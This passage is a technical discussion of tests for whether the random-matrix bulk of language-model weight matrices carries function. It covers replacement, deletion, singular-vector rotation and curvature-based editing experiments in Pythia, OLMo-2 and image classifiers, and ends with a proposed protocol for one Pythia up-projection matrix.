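The published experiments replace whole matrices, outliers included. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in Pythia-1B, using either its own initial values or a new draw from the same initial distribution, and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token of Wikipedia text. The intact model was correct 47.7% of the time.

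| Matrix | Own starting values | Fresh random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value (stored together) | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Attention-output | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| First feedforward matrix | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Second feedforward matrix | 41.1% | 41.0% |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points, and the researchers' choice of random matrix hardly mattered. In the middle layers of their MNIST networks, however, only the layers' own starting values worked as replacements. Pythia's starting values were probably no better than any other random draw by the end of training, since Ding found little trace of them in the attention-output matrices.

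The replacement entries were also much too small. Ding found that the entries of this model's attention-output matrices grew 7.7-fold during training, so the random entries were about 13% as large as the trained ones. Inserting such a matrix is close to deleting the original. Without a deletion test for comparison, we can't tell whether the random matrix contributed anything. The same is true of the GPT-2 results, where randomizing a layer often had a negligible effect. In networks with skip connections, the rest of the signal passes around the damaged layer.

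The best evidence that random weights can be replaceable comes from image classifiers. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) treated each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution. Training sets its covariance, which determines the input directions the neurons respond to and how strongly. They measured the covariances in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and drew new weights from Gaussians with those covariances. When the networks were wide enough, the new ones classified images about as well as the trained ones. In these networks, training changed the covariances but nearly preserved the underlying random matrix.

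The new weights work only if each layer matches the one before it. A newly drawn layer's output is randomly rotated, so the team rotated the next layer's covariance to match. If they had redrawn only one layer, the network would probably have failed, and that layer would have counted as specific under the table above. The label "specific" therefore applies only to the finished network.

Guth and colleagues used networks that have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine channels, and they consider the Gaussian version of their model too restrictive to describe all trained networks. No published experiment seems to have replaced only the bulk of a language model's weight matrix with noise of equal variance. Dewage and colleagues came closest, but they deleted the bulk instead of replacing it.

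### Randomizing the singular vectors

A Gaussian draw doesn't match the spectrum of a heavy-tailed layer, so it changes the sizes of the components as well as their directions. The experimenter can instead keep the singular values of B and randomly rotate its singular vectors within the space they already span. If the bulk follows the MP law closely, this produces the same kind of matrix as a Gaussian draw, so the two tests should agree.

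Rotating the bulk's left singular vectors alone changes only where the layer writes its output, and rotating the right ones alone changes only which inputs it responds to. If rotating just the left vectors harms performance, that would suggest that later layers rely on where the bulk writes.

Yu and colleagues ran a related test on the leading vectors of BERT and found that random vectors could not replace them. No one seems to have published the test on the bulk alone.

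The experimenter should rotate large groups of bulk singular vectors, because a single one may mean very little. When two singular values nearly coincide, a tiny change to the matrix mixes their singular vectors. In the 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix, neighbouring singular values are about 0.002 apart on average. Adding noise 5% as large as the weights couples each pair of neighbours by about 0.0016, enough to mix their vectors heavily. This noise adds only 0.25% to the sum of squares, so the layer would compute almost the same thing with very different bulk vectors. An outlier singular value of 3 lies one unit above the bulk, so the same noise would barely rotate its singular vectors.

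If one bulk vector responds to surnames, for example, a different one might do so after a few more training steps. The bulk as a whole and broad bands within it are stable enough to test.

### Restoring the starting weights

Where a model's starting weights are public, as Pythia's are, an experimenter can take the starting matrix, remove the outlier directions, rescale it to the size of the trained bulk and replace the bulk with it. If performance holds, the network needs nothing that training put in the bulk. If performance then drops when a new random matrix is used instead, the network depends on starting values that training never needed to change. If both replacements hurt performance, the network depends on something that training produced.

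Accuracy alone can understate the damage in this test. When Mason-Williams and colleagues restored the third layer of their MNIST networks, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points but the loss rose by 0.30. The probability the networks assigned to the correct digit therefore typically fell by about a quarter, although that digit usually still ranked highest. Restoring the first layer lowered accuracy by 40 points, so even in one small network the answer depends on the layer.

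### Measuring the output on real activations

A cheaper test leaves the network alone and measures how much of the layer's output comes from the bulk on real text:

bulk share = average |Bx|² / average |Wx|²

If the bulk's share of a layer's output is close to zero, deleting the bulk is probably harmless, unless later layers amplify that small contribution. A large share doesn't prove that the bulk is useful, because later layers may not use what it contributes.

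The average should include the mean activation, because a constant output can still matter to the next layer and the mean may account for a large part of the squared length. Staats and colleagues subtracted the mean before comparing singular vectors with activations, which makes sense for finding directions that vary.

### Measuring loss curvature

Loss curvature measures how fast the network's loss rises when the weights move along some direction. This adds information about whether the output affects the predictions, which the share of the output does not measure. Near the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so curvature largely determines how much a small change in the weights raises the loss.

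A common approximation, K-FAC, estimates the curvature from two averages. A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Under this approximation, deleting a component s·uvᵀ raises the loss by about

½ · s² · (vᵀAv) · (uᵀGu)

The three factors are the size of the component, the activity along its input direction, and the sensitivity of the loss to its output direction. In the earlier example, the product of the first two factors is 9 for the small component with large inputs and 1 for the bulk component. Deleting the small component would therefore do nine times as much harm if the loss were equally sensitive to both outputs. The estimated harm from deleting the whole bulk is half the sum of squared entries of G^(1/2)BA^(1/2). This estimate becomes unreliable when the deletion is large.

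Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this approximation to separate kinds of ability in OLMo-2 7B. They estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens and used the eigenvectors of the two matrices as a new basis for the weights. They then edited two feedforward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, removing the lowest-curvature parts of the weights until 60% of the total curvature remained.

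This reasoning depends on averaging. A memorized passage creates sharp curvature, but only on that passage, and each passage uses different directions. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and none on the rest has an average curvature of 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every input has an average of 1, so it looks a hundred times more important. Low average curvature can therefore mean either that the network never uses a direction or that it depends on that direction completely for a few inputs.

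The results fit the idea that the low-curvature parts contain rarely used information. The table shows how much of the original score the edited model kept.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
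| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

These weights would have looked inert in a study that tested only logical reasoning. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts suffered most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact changed by a few points at most. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which is not a small increase.

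The weights that Merullo and colleagues removed are not the MP bulk, because they chose them by curvature and not by singular value. But they also tried truncation, and it did nearly as well at suppressing memorized text:

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Passages from training data recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
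| Low-curvature parts removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

This supports the view that small components can hold specific learned content. It doesn't settle the question for the bulk, because the team chose the truncation settings that best suppressed memorized text, did not separate bulk from outliers, and did not insert random replacements. Nobody seems to have published a curvature estimate for the fitted bulk of a language model alongside one for a random matrix of equal variance, though it would be easy to compute.

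The same method gave a cleaner result on an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels replaced at random. Removing low-curvature parts from two layers cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, while accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As with the filter that Staats and colleagues applied to noisy labels, the deleted parts had a function, though an unwanted one.

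### Splitting weights without singular vectors

Singular components must be orthogonal, and there can't be more of them than the smaller dimension of the matrix. A network's mechanisms need not meet either constraint, especially if it uses superposition. Parameter decomposition imposes neither. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used it to recover known mechanisms from toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

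Their method writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a leftover. Training adjusts the parts so that the model's output depends on as few of them as possible for any given input, and stays nearly the same when the others are shrunk or removed in any combination. The leftover must be small, and removing it must always leave the output nearly unchanged. It is something like an inert residue, but the team defines it by the effect of removing it, not by the shape of a spectrum.

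Deleting the leftover from all 24 matrices raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had already reached 2.72 after 82% of its training compute, so the increase is as large as the improvement from the remaining 18%.

About 10,000 of the parts were ever in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token. The 24 matrices have 18,432 singular components in total, so the decomposition suggests that nearly half of their rank is unused. However, when the team kept only the parts that the method marked as needed at each token, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The model was therefore using something that the method had marked as unnecessary, which weakens the evidence. The team also did not check whether the unused parts coincide with the MP bulk.

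The work also shows why deleting a whole group at once can hide what its members do. If one part raises a word's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, though deleting either one alone does harm. A bulk could therefore seem inert when deleted whole, even if its parts carry function. Deleting random halves of it as well would reveal this.

Deleting whichever half of the parts does the most damage is too strict a test, because it can make parts with no function look important. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add random interference of size 0.001 to some score, about half of them positive and half negative. Their sum is typically about 0.1 in size. Deleting only the negative ones leaves about 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, which could wreck the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues saw something like this. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging deletions,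 the model's predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25. They argue that a good decomposition need not survive unlimited searching.

### Cutting one layer or cutting them all

Deleting part of one layer may do no harm only because other layers can do the same job. Zhang and colleagues reset blocks of ResNet152 to their starting values one at a time, and the error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. When they reset all the blocks that had seemed unimportant at once, the network performed poorly. Resetting a better-chosen group of about half of them did much less damage.

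Cutting every layer at once has the opposite problem, because small errors add up. If each of 32 layers adds an independent error worth 1% of the squared length of the activations, the total reaches 32% even if no layer amplifies it. The result would look like lost function even if each deletion had removed only noise. In an extreme example, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced trained weights with values predicted by a regression. Replacing them in one layer raised perplexity by 16%, and replacing them in nine or more raised it to above 100,000. The regression predicted the attention-output weights very badly, so the errors were probably much larger than those from deleting a bulk.

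To distinguish accumulated error from function shared across layers, an experimenter can delete the bulk from 1, 2, 4, 8 and then all layers, and add random noise to the same layers of an intact copy, matched to change each layer's output as much as the deletion does. If the harm grows at the same rate in both copies, it is probably just accumulated error. If deleting the bulk from many layers does much more harm than the noise, the layers were probably sharing a function. Dewage and colleagues deleted the bulk from every layer of LLaMA-2-7B without this comparison, so some of the fall in its exam score may be accumulated error.

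Two disturbances of the same size can do different amounts of harm, so the noise needs to be drawn several times. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) disturbed the weights of partly trained image classifiers in different ways and continued training. The size of the disturbance explained only about half of the variation in final accuracy.

### A protocol for one up-projection matrix

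The up-projection in block 10 of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model is a good place to start. It has outliers at both ends of its spectrum, and its starting values are public. It measures 4,096 by 1,024 in the output-by-input convention. The following steps would test its bulk:

1. Split the matrix. Fit the MP edges from the middle of the spectrum, and assign everything above the upper edge or below the lower one to S. Repeat the whole protocol with a second estimate of the noise level, since the edges are uncertain.
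2. Choose the measurements. Use the loss on a million tokens of held-out text, the exact recitation of passages that the model has memorized, and questions about rare facts. Merullo and colleagues found memorized passages by giving the model 64 tokens of its training data and checking whether it produced the next 48.
3. Fix the threshold in advance. A rise in loss of 0.002 is a reasonable limit for one matrix, because the same rise in all 24 blocks would add up to about 0.05.
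4. Delete B, with and without the correction for scale.
5. Replace B with 20 Gaussian draws. If the outliers number 100, removing their directions takes away about 12% of each draw's sum of squares, so the entries need to grow by about 7% to compensate.
6. Replace B with the starting matrix, treated in the same way.
7. Run two controls. Delete outliers that supply as much of the output on real text as B does, which should do clear harm. If it doesn't, the measurements are too insensitive. Then add noise to the intact matrix that changes the output as much as deleting B does, which shows how much harm any disturbance of that size would cause.
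8. Repeat the deletion and the replacement in several blocks at once, and then in all 24.

The bulk is inert if deleting it keeps the loss within the threshold and leaves recitation and rare facts intact. Deleting it in all 24 blocks should also do no more harm than the matching noise. This result would apply only to the released model, and a fine-tuned copy would need its own test.

The bulk is replaceable if deleting it pushes the loss past the threshold and the random draws bring the loss back within it. If all 20 draws succeed, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all possible draws would succeed.

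The bulk is specific if the effects of deleting it and replacing it both exceed the threshold. If the starting matrix works as a replacement where fresh random draws fail, the network depends on random values set before training. If the starting matrix fails too, training produced whatever the network needs, though that could still be gradient noise to which the other layers adapted.

One more experiment could test whether the bulk stores information or matters only because other layers have adapted to it. Researchers would replace the bulk with a fresh random draw, freeze it, and briefly train the other matrices on text that contains none of the memorized passages or rare facts. They would train an unaltered copy in the same way, since any extra training may erase some memories. If the altered model then matches the copy on both general loss and memorized content, the old bulk mattered only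 because other layers had adapted to it. If it matches on general loss but recalls less of the memorized content, the old bulk held information that no random matrix could supply.
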